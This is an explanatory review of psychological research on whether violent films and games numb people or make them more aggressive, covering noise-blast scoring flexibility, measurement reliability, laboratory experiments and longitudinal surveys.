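*Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version. A participant believes she is racing someone to click a rectangle when it turns from yellow to red. Before each round, she sets the volume and duration of a noise blast, up to 100 decibels and five seconds. If she wins, her opponent supposedly hears it through headphones, and if she loses, she hears a blast her opponent supposedly chose. A program actually decides who wins and how loud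 the blasts are. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

After 25 rounds of the competitive reaction time task (CRTT), researchers have 50 numbers for each participant, a volume and a duration for each round, and need to reduce them to a score. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) lists some of the ways they have done this. Bushman and Baumeister added the volume and duration from the first round only, because nobody had yet provoked the participant. Lindsay and Anderson multiplied volume by the logarithm of duration and averaged the result over all 25 rounds. Carnagey and Anderson used the square root of duration instead. Anderson and Carnagey later dropped duration. They averaged the volume and also counted how often participants set it to 8 or more out of 10. According to Lobbestael and colleagues, Elson had found 157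 different scoring methods in 130 publications by 2016, and researchers had used most of them only once and rarely explained their choice.

To see whether the choice matters, Elson and colleagues applied published scorings to data from three experiments. The most striking results came from one in which 84 people played a shooting game for twelve minutes. Half had a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while the others had a toy gun that fired tennis balls. For each of 13 scorings, the researchers calculated a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the violence had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a positive result. The p-value was below 0.001 for the number of very loud blasts, 0.045 for average volume after a lost round, 0.074 for average volume over all rounds, and 0.959 for duration in the opening round.

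The players with the grenade launcher had also chosen the quietest settings, 1 to 3, more often, so their loud and quiet blasts largely cancelled out in the average. A researcher could therefore have used the data from the same 84 people to conclude that violent games make players more aggressive, less aggressive or neither. None of the 13 scorings gave a positive result in the largest of the three experiments, which had 214 people, while one of the six possible scorings did in the smallest.

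### What flexible scoring costs

Suppose violent stories have no effect on noise blasts, but a team tries five scorings and reports whichever one works. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the scorings were independent, the chance that at least one would give a false positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The real risk is lower, because the results of scorings based on the same blasts tend to correlate. In the two experiments where Elson and colleagues could check, participants' average volume and average duration correlated at 0.82 and 0.76. If the results of all five scorings correlated with one another at 0.8, the chance of a false positive would be about 13%, still more than double the 5% that readers would assume. A team can run this risk without being dishonest. Elson and colleagues think researchers usually changed the task in good faith, and researchers can easily believe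 in hindsight that the scoring that gave a significant result was the sensible one.

*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that the task's flexibility is useful because it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reanalysed data from 600 people and found that different scorings had quite similar relationships with personality traits. This supports the task but doesn't contradict Elson and colleagues. A trait like psychopathy affects how people behave over years, so its relationship with noise blasts may hold across different scorings even when the small effect of twelve minutes of gaming does not.

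Researchers can prevent the problem by preregistering one scoring method. Lobbestael and colleagues analysed data from 423 people and found that settings before the opponent's first blast formed one cluster and settings after it formed another, so they recommend averaging each set separately. It is simpler to use a task that produces only one number. For example, Hilgard et al. (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, had participants assign a partner between 0 and 80 seconds in ice water, in ten-second steps.

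### Reliability and validity

A preregistered score can still be a poor measure. A good measure is *reliable*, meaning it gives consistent results, and *valid*, meaning it measures what researchers think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable, but its readings are wrong. A scale that reported your height as your weight could be just as consistent, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of weight.

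Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, roughly the proportion of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not random error. Unreliable measures make relationships look weaker than they are. If *r* is the true correlation, the correlation researchers should expect to observe is

*r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between the hours of violent AI video teenagers watch and their numbness to suffering is 0.20. If a questionnaire measures the hours with a reliability of 0.8 and a brain scan measures numbness with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.13. Researchers need about 190 teenagers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, but about 490 for the same chance of detecting the weaker observed correlation.

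In an experiment, the researchers know who watched what, so only unreliability in the outcome measure shrinks the observed effect. If the measure's reliability is 0.5, a true *d* of 0.2 will appear as about 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14. A null result from a small study with an unreliable measure is therefore weak evidence of no effect.

All this assumes the errors are random. If the teenagers who exaggerate how much gore they watch also exaggerate how little it bothers them, their boasting will make the correlation look stronger than it is.

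The noise-blast task is reliable in the sense that people who choose loud blasts in some rounds tend to choose them in others. Lobbestael and colleagues cite reliabilities from 0.85 to 0.99, though these don't show that people would make the same choices a month later. The task's validity is harder to establish. In the largest experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the opponent's last blast explained, on average, about a third of the variation in a participant's settings from one round to the next, so participants were partly responding to the computer that played the opponent. Participants in these tasks may also just want to win. Lobbestael and colleagues told theirs that a blast could affect the opponent's performance in the next round, which gives a competitive person a reason to turn up the volume without any ill will.

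### When participants guess the purpose

Any measure of behaviour or opinion can give misleading results if participants work out what the study is about. Hilgard et al. had students write an essay about abortion and play a violent or less violent game. The students then saw their partner's supposed verdict on the essay, "This is the stupidest thing I've ever read", and decided how long he should keep his fist in ice water. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about what they thought the study's purpose was, which included some false purposes as decoys. The researchers excluded 114 of the 446 students because they recognised that the study was about video games and aggression.

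McCarthy and Elson describe how such a person might reason. He has just been insulted and given a chance to hurt someone, so he assumes the researchers want to see aggression. The quickest way to collect his money and leave is to act aggressively and hide his suspicion. A keen gamer might instead behave gently to defend his hobby.

Excluding these people shrinks the sample and can also bias the comparison. If 35% of the people who read violent stories guess the purpose, but only 15% of those who read mild ones do, the exclusions remove more alert and suspicious people from the violent group, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. It is better to prevent guessing, for instance by presenting the stories and the outcome measure as two unrelated studies a week apart. Sweat and brain activity are harder to adjust on purpose, though even in a scanner people can look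 away or think about something else.

### Does any measure predict conduct outside the laboratory?

Laboratory aggression has to be mild. McCarthy and Elson note that the most harm a laboratory can allow is probably about the least that would count as unambiguous aggression. Critics such as Ferguson and Rueda (2009), in *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, doubt that participants believe noise blasts do any harm. McCarthy and Elson reply that mild discomfort is still a small harm, but they agree that the tasks represent only a narrow range of aggression. Participants also can't walk away, which is what most people do when a stranger is unpleasant and, as *Hit or Run* observes, is usually an option in real confrontations.

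Supporters of the noise-blast task point out that aggressive people choose louder blasts. These people may also get into more fights, but we may still learn little from the blasts about what causes fights. Elson and colleagues report this argument from Tedeschi and Quigley, who draw an analogy with hot weather. Heat makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, but nobody would conclude that drinking is the same kind of behaviour as harsh judgement.

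*Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* provides the best direct test among these studies. It describes two preregistered studies, of 177 and 167 people, that used a standardized version of the task. Scores agreed with other laboratory measures of aggression, rose when researchers provoked the participants, and were higher in people with aggressive traits. Evidence that the scores reflected aggression outside the laboratory was mixed.

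Norm elicitation has a better record, since Krupka and Weber used it to predict choices that cost people real money. But those choices also took place in experiments and involved a few dollars. No measure in this section lets researchers convert a score into a probability that someone will hurt a stranger or walk past one who needs help. Anyone who claims that AI outputs change conduct should therefore observe conduct that matters in its own right, such as whether pupils step in when they see bullying, and use laboratory tasks only as supporting evidence.

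| Claim | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People feel less when they see suffering | Skin conductance and heart rate; brain response to others' pain; rated unpleasantness | Bodily and brain signals don't identify the feeling; ratings can shift when feelings don't |
| People find cruelty more acceptable | Ratings of borderline acts | People give answers that sound decent |
| People think cruelty is more common or more widely approved of | Estimated percentages, checked against a survey; paid matching of others' answers | Many people misunderstand the matching game, and answers depend on whom they have to match |
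| People act differently | Observed helping or bullying; puzzle, ice-water and noise-blast tasks | Real incidents are hard to observe; laboratory harm is mild, and its link to conduct elsewhere is uncertain |
| A community's norms have changed | Matching answers averaged by community; how often people object to cruelty | Researchers need many communities, and people may stop objecting out of fear or boredom |

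## What laboratory experiments on violent games and films found

Psychologists have tested the desensitization hypothesis with violent films since the 1970s, and later with violent games. In most experiments, they randomly assign people to a violent film or game or a milder one, and minutes later measure how each group responds to violence that is real or seems real. The group assigned to the violent version has usually responded less. But two trials in which people played over weeks found no desensitization, and an experiment whose violent and mild games were otherwise nearly identical found no clear effect on aggression.

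### Children who were slow to fetch an adult

In 1974 Drabman and Thomas asked children to keep an eye on some younger ones and to fetch an adult if there was trouble. The younger children then appeared to start fighting. Children who had just watched a violent film were slower to get help.

People were still citing this and three similar experiments twenty years later, when Molitor and Hirsch (1994) repeated the procedure with newer material in *Children's Toleration of Real-Life Aggression after Exposure to Media Violence*. Fourth and fifth graders watched either an edited version of *The Karate Kid* or events from the 1984 Olympics. As before, the children who saw the violent film tolerated more aggression from others, and the effect was stronger in boys. Olympic sport was a good comparison because it is also exciting and competitive. But *The Karate Kid* is about a bullied boy who wins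 respect by fighting, so the children may have responded to its moral as well as its violence.

The meaning of a slow response is also unclear. The child may feel less alarm, which would be desensitization. She may have come to see a scuffle as ordinary, which would be normalization. Or she may think that an adult who has just shown her a violent film won't mind more fighting, in which case the effect might vanish with a different adult. A survey of 431 children in *Effects of long-term viewing of television violence* fits normalization, since those who watched a lot of violent television were more likely to expect others to use force in a conflict. But nobody assigned those children their viewing, and some may have expected violence because they had seen it at home or at school.

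### Repeated films and the judgment of a rape victim

*Physiological Desensitization and Judgments About Female Victims of Violence* (Linz, Donnerstein and Adams, 1989) describes two experiments in which Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod tested whether violent films make men less sympathetic to victims. In the one published in 1988, men watched five full-length films of sexual violence over two weeks. By the last day, they reported less anxiety and depression than on the first, saw less violence in the films and found them less degrading to women. They then watched a videotaped rape trial, which they thought was part of a separate study, and expressed less sympathy for the victim than men who had not seen the films. They also expressed less empathy for rape victims in general. In the 1984 experiment, men who had watched such films thought the victim in a different trial was less injured than the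 comparison group did.

These experiments match the usual worry more closely than most later ones, because they exposed people repeatedly and then asked them about a realistic victim in another setting. But the comparison group in the 1984 experiment watched no films, so we can't tell whether violence, sexual content or something else made the difference. The drop in ratings from one film to the next is weaker evidence, because people may just have changed their idea of what counts as a violent film.

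The earlier experiments relied on what men said about their own reactions, so Linz and colleagues ran a new one that measured heart rate. They randomly assigned 63 male students to watch 90 minutes of either scenes from slasher films, in most of which a woman dies, or non-violent sex scenes and exciting footage such as the races in *Chariots of Fire*. Everyone then watched two five-minute clips of a man attacking a woman. In the most violent part of the first clip, the slasher group's heart rate averaged 72 beats per minute, compared with 78 in the other group. The difference was similar in the second clip but just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

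Revulsion can also slow the heart, so a lower heart rate doesn't necessarily mean numbness. The mood results are also ambiguous. The comparison group became more hostile, anxious and depressed during the clips, while the slasher group did not. But the slasher group was already in a worse mood when the clips began, so these men's mood may have had less room to worsen.

The slasher group also thought the victims were less injured but held the attackers more responsible, which would be surprising if the films had made the viewers callous. Linz and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how strongly the men's bodies reacted and how they judged the victims, though one would be expected if numbness had changed their judgments. They had also excluded men who scored high on hostility or psychoticism, in case the films made them dangerous. This was prudent, but it removed the people who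 might have been most affected.

### Games, bodies and strangers in need

The best-known experiment on games and bodily reactions is Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman's *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization* (2007). Students played one of eight games for 20 minutes and then watched a ten-minute tape of real violence. *Video Games Numb Players To Violence* (CBS News, 2006) reports that 257 students took part and that the tape showed shootings, prison fights and courtroom outbursts. It lists *Mortal Kombat* and *Carmageddon* among the violent games and *3D Pinball* among the nonviolent ones.

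The two groups had similar heart rates and skin conductance just after playing, so the violent games had not left people calmer before the tape began. During the tape, both readings were lower in those who had played a violent game. Revulsion is an unlikely explanation, because it might slow the heart but should make people sweat more. The weaker reaction could instead come from contrast, since a prison fight may look tame to someone who has just spent 20 minutes running over pedestrians in a game. If so, the effect could disappear as the memory of the game fades.

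Bushman and Anderson then tested whether violent games make people less helpful. In *Comfortably Numb* (2009), 320 students played a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes and then filled in a long questionnaire. While they worked, they heard a recording of two people fighting outside the door over a girlfriend or boyfriend. An experimenter threw a chair to the floor and kicked the door to make the fight convincing. It ended with one person storming off and the other groaning about a twisted ankle. Students who came out to help took an average of 73 seconds if they had played a violent game and 16 seconds if they had not, according to The University Record's *Violent media numb viewers to pain of others*.

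That large gap is in how quickly students helped. Yong (2009), in *Violent films and games delay people from helping others*, points out that students who had played violent games were no less likely to help. Few students helped at all, and he reports that 11% of those whose favourite games involved fighting did so, compared with 26% of those who preferred non-violent games. At most about 83 of the 320 students therefore helped, so a few very slow ones could have greatly affected the averages. Students who had played violent games were also less likely to say they had heard the fight. Bushman and Anderson count this as a sign of numbness, but it might be inattention. Later attempts to show that violent games make people less helpful have not always succeeded. Tear and Nielsen published a "failure to demonstrate" the effect in 2013 and presented "further failures" the following year.

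*Comfortably Numb* also describes a field study outside a cinema. A young woman with a bandaged ankle dropped her crutches and struggled to pick them up while researchers timed how long people took to help. Pacific Standard's *Violent Imagery Leaves Viewers 'Comfortably Numb'* identifies the films as *The Ruins*, a violent horror film, and *Nim's Island*, a family film. All 162 people helped, but those who had just seen *The Ruins* took 26% longer. People arriving for the two films helped equally quickly, which suggests the horror film had not just attracted less helpful people.

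The field study's advantage is that it observed ordinary people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Its weaknesses are that the researchers did not assign people to films and, as Yong notes, the person timing them must have known which film they had seen. The choice of films is a bigger problem, because *The Ruins* is more frightening and more depressing than *Nim's Island* as well as more violent. Observing more people would not show which of these differences affected their behavior. Researchers would need to use several films of each kind.

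### The brain response and the noise blasts

In *This is your brain on violent video games*, Engelhardt, Bartholow and colleagues (2011) tested whether numbness to violence was linked to aggression. From a pool of more than 2,000 students, they chose 35 who played a lot of violent games and 35 who played few or none. They randomly assigned each student to play a violent or non-violent game for 25 minutes, then recorded the P3, a brain response measured at the scalp, while the student looked at violent photographs. The students then set noise blasts for an opponent who didn't exist. The analysis covered 64 of the 70 students.

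Among students with little experience of violent games, the P3 averaged 11.9 microvolts after a violent game and 15.4 after a non-violent one (*d* = 0.85). Only about 32 students were in this group, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to very large (the confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.1 to 1.6). Across both levels of experience, students who had played a violent game chose harsher blasts than those who had played a non-violent one (*d* = 0.70).

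The researchers then used a *mediation analysis* to test whether the violent game made inexperienced students more aggressive by numbing them. Students with a smaller P3 tended to give harsher blasts, and once the analysis accounted for P3 size, the choice of game explained much less of the aggression. Numbing would produce this pattern, but so could other things, because the researchers randomly assigned the games but not the brain responses. For example, if a violent game made some students irritable and distracted, it could shrink their P3 and make their blasts harsher without either change causing the other.

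The numbing explanation doesn't easily account for the results from experienced players. Their P3 was small whichever game they played, yet the violent game increased their aggression about as much as it did for everyone else, so a fresh drop in the P3 can't explain the increase. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that these players may already have been too desensitized for one more session to lower their P3 further. They also acknowledge that some unmeasured trait might both attract people to violent games and weaken their response to violent pictures.

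### Why a shooter and a pinball game make a poor comparison

Random assignment makes the people in the two groups similar, but the games they play can still differ in ways other than violence. *Mortal Kombat* has an opponent trying to beat the player, while *3D Pinball* does not. Games also differ in pace, difficulty and how awkward the controls are. Any of these differences could produce the effect that researchers attribute to violence.

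Competition is an obvious possible confound. A student who has lost six fights in a row may turn up the noise because he is annoyed about losing. Difficulty can also increase aggression, and Hilgard et al. cite experiments by Przybylski and colleagues in which frustration with the controls, but not violence, seemed to cause it. Confounds could also make players appear numb. After 20 tense minutes of trying to stay alive in a game, a player might find almost any video less exciting than after a gentle game of pinball.

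Experimenters knew about this problem and tried to choose games that players rated alike. In *Comfortably Numb*, players rated the violent and non-violent games as about equally exciting, absorbing and fun, among other qualities, but Yong's list of these qualities doesn't include competitiveness or difficulty. Engelhardt and colleagues checked that their games were about equally frustrating. However, Hilgard et al. point out that a small pilot study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two games are the same. Adjusting for the ratings statistically doesn't solve the problem either, because inaccurate ratings lead researchers to adjust too little.

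Hilgard et al. avoided most of this by making their own versions of a single game, the 1994 shooter *Doom II*. In the violent version, players killed aliens, who exploded in gore. In the milder one, the aliens looked like blobs of snot. They were lost and confused, and the player sent them home with a "zorcher" that resembled a remote control. Both versions had the same controls, levels and enemy behaviour. The researchers varied difficulty separately. In the hard versions the aliens fought back, while in the easy ones they walked slowly towards the player and waited.

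The analysis included 275 male students, who each played one of the four versions for 15 minutes. After the insult to their essays, players of the violent versions assigned their partner an average of about 52 seconds in the ice water, and players of the milder versions about 49. The effect of violence was *d* = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.35. Difficulty had a similarly small effect (*d* = 0.10), so the experiment doesn't support the idea that frustration explains the earlier results either. It didn't test competition separately.

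Hilgard et al. measured the strength of their evidence for no effect with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed data. Their result was 14 times more probable if violence had no effect than if the effect was around 0.43, the estimate in a review by Anderson and colleagues. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, who defend the effect, later argued that it is still about 0.30 after allowing for publication bias. The result was only twice as probable under no effect as under that smaller effect, which is weak evidence that there is no effect.

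Engelhardt and Bartholow, who had led the 2011 brain study, also co-wrote this paper, so it would be hard to dismiss the result as the work of people who had always doubted the effect. However, about 29% of the students chose the maximum time in the ice water, which could have hidden some of the difference between groups. More importantly, the experiment measured aggression after an insult, not reactions to suffering, so it doesn't directly contradict Carnagey's findings about heart rate and skin conductance.

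The milder game might also have been violent enough to have an effect. Hilgard et al. mention earlier work suggesting that cartoon violence increases aggression as much as explicit violence does. They find this implausible, and their students mostly disagreed that the milder game was violent. But if it were true, comparing the gory game with the milder one would miss most of the effect, and a bright, Pixar-like style would be no reason to worry less about violent content.

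### Two months and two weeks of play

Kühn and colleagues (2018) ran a much longer trial, in which they asked one group to play *Grand Theft Auto V* for 30 minutes a day for two months. They found no significant effect on empathy or the brain activity associated with it. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (2023), Lengersdorff and colleagues call this trial an important starting point but find four faults with it. The comparison group played a very different game. Players can spend hours driving around in *Grand Theft Auto V* without hurting anyone. Kühn and colleagues didn't control how much people actually played, and they took the lack of a significant result as evidence of no effect.

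Lengersdorff and colleagues designed an experiment to fix these problems. Eighty-nine men who had not played violent games for at least a year came to the laboratory for seven one-hour sessions over two weeks. Forty-five of them played a version of *Grand Theft Auto V* with blood and screams, in which they killed as many characters as they could. The other 44 played a nonviolent version, in which they photographed characters. Each man earned a cent for every two kills or photographs. The men in the violent group killed an average of 2,845 characters each.

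The men had a brain scan before the first session and another at least 24 hours after the last. During both scans, another man seemed to receive painful or painless shocks, and the men rated his pain and how unpleasant they themselves felt. In the second scan, they also rated how unpleasant they felt after looking at violent and neutral pictures.

The researchers planned to use Bayes factors to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way. They counted a factor above 3 as support for an effect, one below 1/3 as support for no effect, and anything in between as inconclusive. The factor was 0.13 for the unpleasantness the men themselves felt, so the data were nearly eight times as probable if the violent game had no numbing effect as if it had one. It was 0.15 for the violent pictures, which the violent group rated, if anything, as slightly more unpleasant. For the other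 man's pain it was 0.324, only just below 1/3.

The size of the change needs more care. The paper says that the violent group's reaction to the other man's pain, compared with his painless shocks, fell by 1.56 points relative to the control group on the painfulness question, and by 0.9 on the unpleasantness question. These conversions appear to be wrong. The statistical model codes group, session and pain level as −1 or 1, so moving from one value to the other doubles the coefficient each time. For painfulness, the difference is therefore

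2 × 2 × 2 × (−0.78) ≈ −6.2 points

and for unpleasantness it is −3.6. Each is about a tenth of the average reaction. The 95% intervals run from −15 to 3 and from −11 to 4, so they include no change but also a drop of nearly a third. The slip doesn't affect the Bayes factors, which come from the model itself. Still, the evidence is against numbing of the size that earlier reviews would predict, not against any numbing at all.

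The brain scans add less than expected because their test-retest reliability, which worried the editors, was close to zero. In the three brain regions, the correlation between a man's response in the first scan and his response in the second was −0.01, 0.00 and 0.03, so the first scan did not predict whether he would respond more or less than average in the second. For the ratings, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.91.

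Lengersdorff and colleagues reply, correctly, that a group's average can shift even when individual differences are unstable. But when they simulated a real effect of *d* = 0.3, the scan analysis detected it 14% of the time and wrongly supported "no effect" 30% of the time. The analysis of unpleasantness ratings detected it 85% of the time and almost never wrongly supported "no effect." The researchers say they would not find the scan results convincing on their own, so their case depends mainly on the ratings.

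The editors also noted that the results may be specific to the participants, who were all men aged 18 to 35 with no history of psychiatric or neurological disorder. The researchers had excluded regular players because they might already be desensitized, but young men who avoid violent games may be unusual in other ways. On a questionnaire, the participants showed no sign of being more empathetic than 132 other young men. Engelhardt and colleagues also found that a single session reduced the brain response only in people with little experience of violent games, which suggests that newcomers were a sensible choice. None of this shows whether the results apply to children, who are the main concern about the vegetable clips.

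### A passing state or a lasting change

The long and short experiments may both be right, because violent games could dull people's reactions briefly without causing lasting change. Carnagey's students watched real violence soon after playing, whereas Lengersdorff's men had at least a day for any effect to wear off.

Several temporary processes could affect a test minutes after play. One is *priming*, in which recent experience brings related thoughts to mind more easily. A violent game can also cause stress, and Lengersdorff and colleagues note that stress-like responses may last from minutes to hours and affect how people treat others. These processes can matter while they last, as they could for the person with the twisted ankle. But they differ from a gradual loss of feeling, and researchers can't tell them apart if they test people only once, straight after exposure.

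The studies differed in more than timing. Carnagey and colleagues measured heart rate and skin conductance, while the evidence from the longer trial comes mostly from ratings. The games and comparison conditions also differed. A better test would measure the same people in the same way ten minutes after play and again the next day. If the numbing appeared the first time but not the second, the passage of time would be the most likely explanation.

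Researchers who defend the short-term results argue that brief effects can add up. According to the general aggression model, the theory behind much of this work, people who repeatedly encounter violence while having fun gradually stop finding it upsetting. Seven hours of play may be too little to cause this change. Lengersdorff and colleagues accept that regular players can spend 16 hours on games in two weeks, and that people who choose to play may react differently from those paid to take part. They also acknowledge that an effect too small for their study to detect could matter when millions of people play.

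These are reasonable points, but if each session has a small, lasting numbing effect, some of it should be measurable a day after the seventh. A defender who thinks the build-up is slower than that needs to say how many hours it takes. The best evidence for a slow build-up in these experiments is that the experienced players in Engelhardt's study had a much smaller P3 than the inexperienced ones, 8.4 microvolts against 13.6 (*d* = 1.30). But those players had chosen their own games, so the difference may have existed before they started playing. Anderson and colleagues' *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a review that takes the risks to be real, calls for more laboratory and field experiments, and for large studies that follow people over time to measure the effect on the most severe violence.

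## What surveys and natural experiments found outside the laboratory

None of the laboratory trials lasted longer than two months, but people who worry about violent media are usually concerned about its effects over years. Researchers can't randomly assign children to years of violent media, so to study slow change they have to find people whose exposure already differs and then work out why it differs.

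A single survey can show whether people who play violent games are more aggressive than others, but not which came first. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows the order of events. Researchers can use game companies' records instead of relying on players' memories, though the records don't show why someone played more in a given week. The closest thing to random assignment is an event that changes exposure for reasons unrelated to the viewers, such as a television signal reaching a remote valley for the first time.

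### A survey in which players didn't rate their own games

*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019), a registered report, surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and one carer for each in March 2018. Each carer answered five questions about the teenager's conduct in the past month, such as whether he or she often fought with or bullied other children, and then left the room. The teenagers named up to three games they had played most that month and said how long they played each. A coder who didn't know the purpose of the study looked up every game in PEGI, the European rating system, and marked it as violent if it had PEGI's violence badge.

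In many earlier surveys, teenagers rated both the violence of their games and their own aggression. Those who exaggerated or played down both would have made the link between them look stronger than it was. Aggressive teenagers may also notice more violence in a game than gentle ones do. Using official ratings and carers' reports avoids both problems, although the teenagers still had to estimate their own hours.

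After adjusting for gender and aggressive personality traits, Przybylski and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.01 between violent video game play and carers' ratings of aggression, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. This was clearly smaller than 0.21, an estimate from earlier surveys that they had committed in advance to using as a comparison.

The adjustment may have hidden part of an effect. If years of violent games had made a boy more aggressive in general, the analysis would have counted this as part of his personality and not as an effect of the games. Without any adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, which may overstate the effect because boys both play more violent games and behave more aggressively than girls. Even the upper end of its confidence interval is only about 0.15, so on either analysis the teenagers who played violent games were at most slightly more aggressive.

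Przybylski and Weinstein included the statement "I spend a lot of time playing video games" only as a check. Teenagers' agreement with it correlated with carers' ratings at 0.25, and the researchers admit that without a preregistered plan they might have made this their main finding.

### Repeated surveys and the acceptance of aggression

Przybylski and Weinstein measured how teenagers behaved, not whether they found aggression acceptable. The psychologist Barbara Krahé and her colleagues in Germany have studied that question for two decades, and their results are more worrying. Hodder Education Magazines' *Violent video games and aggression* describes a 2004 survey in which 13-year-olds who played violent games more often also found aggression more acceptable. Möller and Krahé later questioned 143 pupils twice, 30 months apart. Those who had played more violent games at the start were more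 physically aggressive at the end, and greater acceptance of aggression seemed to explain part of the link.

Krahé and Möller (2010) found a similar result in a larger study, *Longitudinal effects of media violence on aggression and empathy among German adolescents*, which surveyed 1,237 pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils who reported using more violent media in the first survey reported more physical aggression and less empathy in the second.

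Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression*, followed 276 German players for a year and found evidence that aggressive people choose violent games. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* surveyed Chinese pupils three times and reports that exposure and aggression each influenced the other. *The mediating role of sympathy in the relationship between media violence* (2020) surveyed 878 adolescents in the Netherlands once a year for three years. It distinguished sympathy, or concern for someone who is suffering, from empathy, which includes sharing that person's feelings. Neither significantly mediated an effect of violent media on aggressive or helpful behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that violent media change behaviour by numbing people, although sympathy was more closely related to violent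 media than empathy was.

### How stable differences can look like effects

Most of these studies use a *cross-lagged model*, which tests whether violent viewing at the first survey predicts an outcome such as acceptance of aggression at the second, among pupils who began with the same acceptance score. This doesn't rule out the possibility that tolerant pupils simply choose violent media, because questionnaires measure tolerance imperfectly and pupils with the same score can still differ in tolerance.

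Imagine a school where each pupil has a fixed tolerance of aggression that no film or game can change. Tolerant pupils watch a little more violence, so viewing correlates with acceptance at 0.2 in both surveys. Mood and luck also affect their answers, so acceptance scores from the two surveys correlate at only 0.6. The cross-lagged effect of viewing on later acceptance, in standard deviations, will be

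(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

The true effect is zero, but the model estimates a positive one because viewing is a second clue to each pupil's fixed tolerance. If two boys both score 40 on acceptance, the one who watches more violence is probably more tolerant, and his next score will probably be higher. If viewing is as stable as acceptance, the same arithmetic also produces an effect of 0.08 from acceptance to viewing, and researchers may conclude that the two cause each other.

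*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* followed 980 people and found that their friends' violent play weakly predicted their later aggression (0.09), while their own play did not (−0.07, which could be chance). If violent games spread aggression through friendships, comparing players with non-players would miss much of the harm. But people also choose friends who resemble them, which could produce the 0.09 without any contagion.

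A *random-intercept model* handles stable differences between people better. It estimates each person's usual level and tests what happens when they depart from it. For example, it can test whether a girl who plays more violent games than usual for half a year is then more aggressive than is usual for her. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) used this approach in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* They surveyed Czech adolescents every six months (3,010 of them, according to The Star's *Do violent video games make young people more aggressive?*, 2024) and found no evidence that violent play made individuals more aggressive or less empathetic.

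Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. One of their objections is that the survey began partway through childhood. If violent games had already changed a child by the age of 11, the change would now be part of her usual level, and the model would leave it out of the estimated effect. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko and colleagues reply that older pupils should then show signs of greater accumulated harm than younger ones, and they don't. This is a good reply if the harm is still growing during adolescence, but harm that levelled off before 11 would produce no age difference.

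They also disagree about how to score pupils who play several games. Lacko and colleagues used each pupil's most violent game, while Teng and Bushman preferred an average that also accounted for playing time. When Lacko and colleagues tried several scorings, some results changed, but none consistently supported desensitization. Lacko and colleagues also say that Teng and Bushman's data contain errors, including an average of 4 for a pupil whose games scored 2, 4 and 3.

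### Testing norms more directly

Few of these surveys asked what teenagers thought other people did or approved of. Fikkers's *Peer Norms, Media Violence, and Aggression* did, surveying 943 adolescents twice. Violent media were linked to later aggression through the approval that adolescents expected from their peers. This indirect effect increased aggression among adolescents who thought their peers were very aggressive and reduced it among those who thought they were not. If this is right, the same clip could normalize cruelty in one school and make it less acceptable in another. The finding needs replication, because it comes from the most complicated of the three models the researchers tested and the only one the data supported.

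Krahé's group also tested a five-week school programme to reduce pupils' use of violent media, comparing about 350 participants with a matched group. Möller, Krahé and Busching report that the programme also reduced aggression among pupils who had been highly aggressive at the start, and that a fall in their acceptance of aggression explained the change. An intervention like this gives stronger evidence than a survey that only observes people. But the lessons showed pupils that their teachers disapprove of media violence, which could have changed their attitudes, or just their answers, even if their viewing stayed the same.

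The comparison group was essential because acceptance of aggression changes with age. Krahé and Busching (2014), in *Interplay of normative beliefs and behavior in developmental patterns*, found that it fell over four yearly surveys of 1,854 German adolescents. Without a comparison group, researchers who surveyed teenagers before and after a year of watching gory vegetable clips might conclude that the clips had made them less accepting of aggression.

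### Recorded play

All of these surveys relied on people to report how much they played or watched. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) instead used the start and end times of every session, supplied by the games' publishers. The study covered 2,580 players of *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*, a game in which characters explode into blood and body parts. Three times over six weeks, players rated from 1 to 7 how often they had felt angry in the previous two weeks.

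Using a random-intercept model, the researchers found that when someone played an hour a day more than usual, their anger in the next fortnight fell by a negligible amount, about 0.01 points for *Apex Legends* and 0.02 for *Outriders*. They suggested half a point as the smallest change that would matter, but admitted that this threshold was arbitrary.

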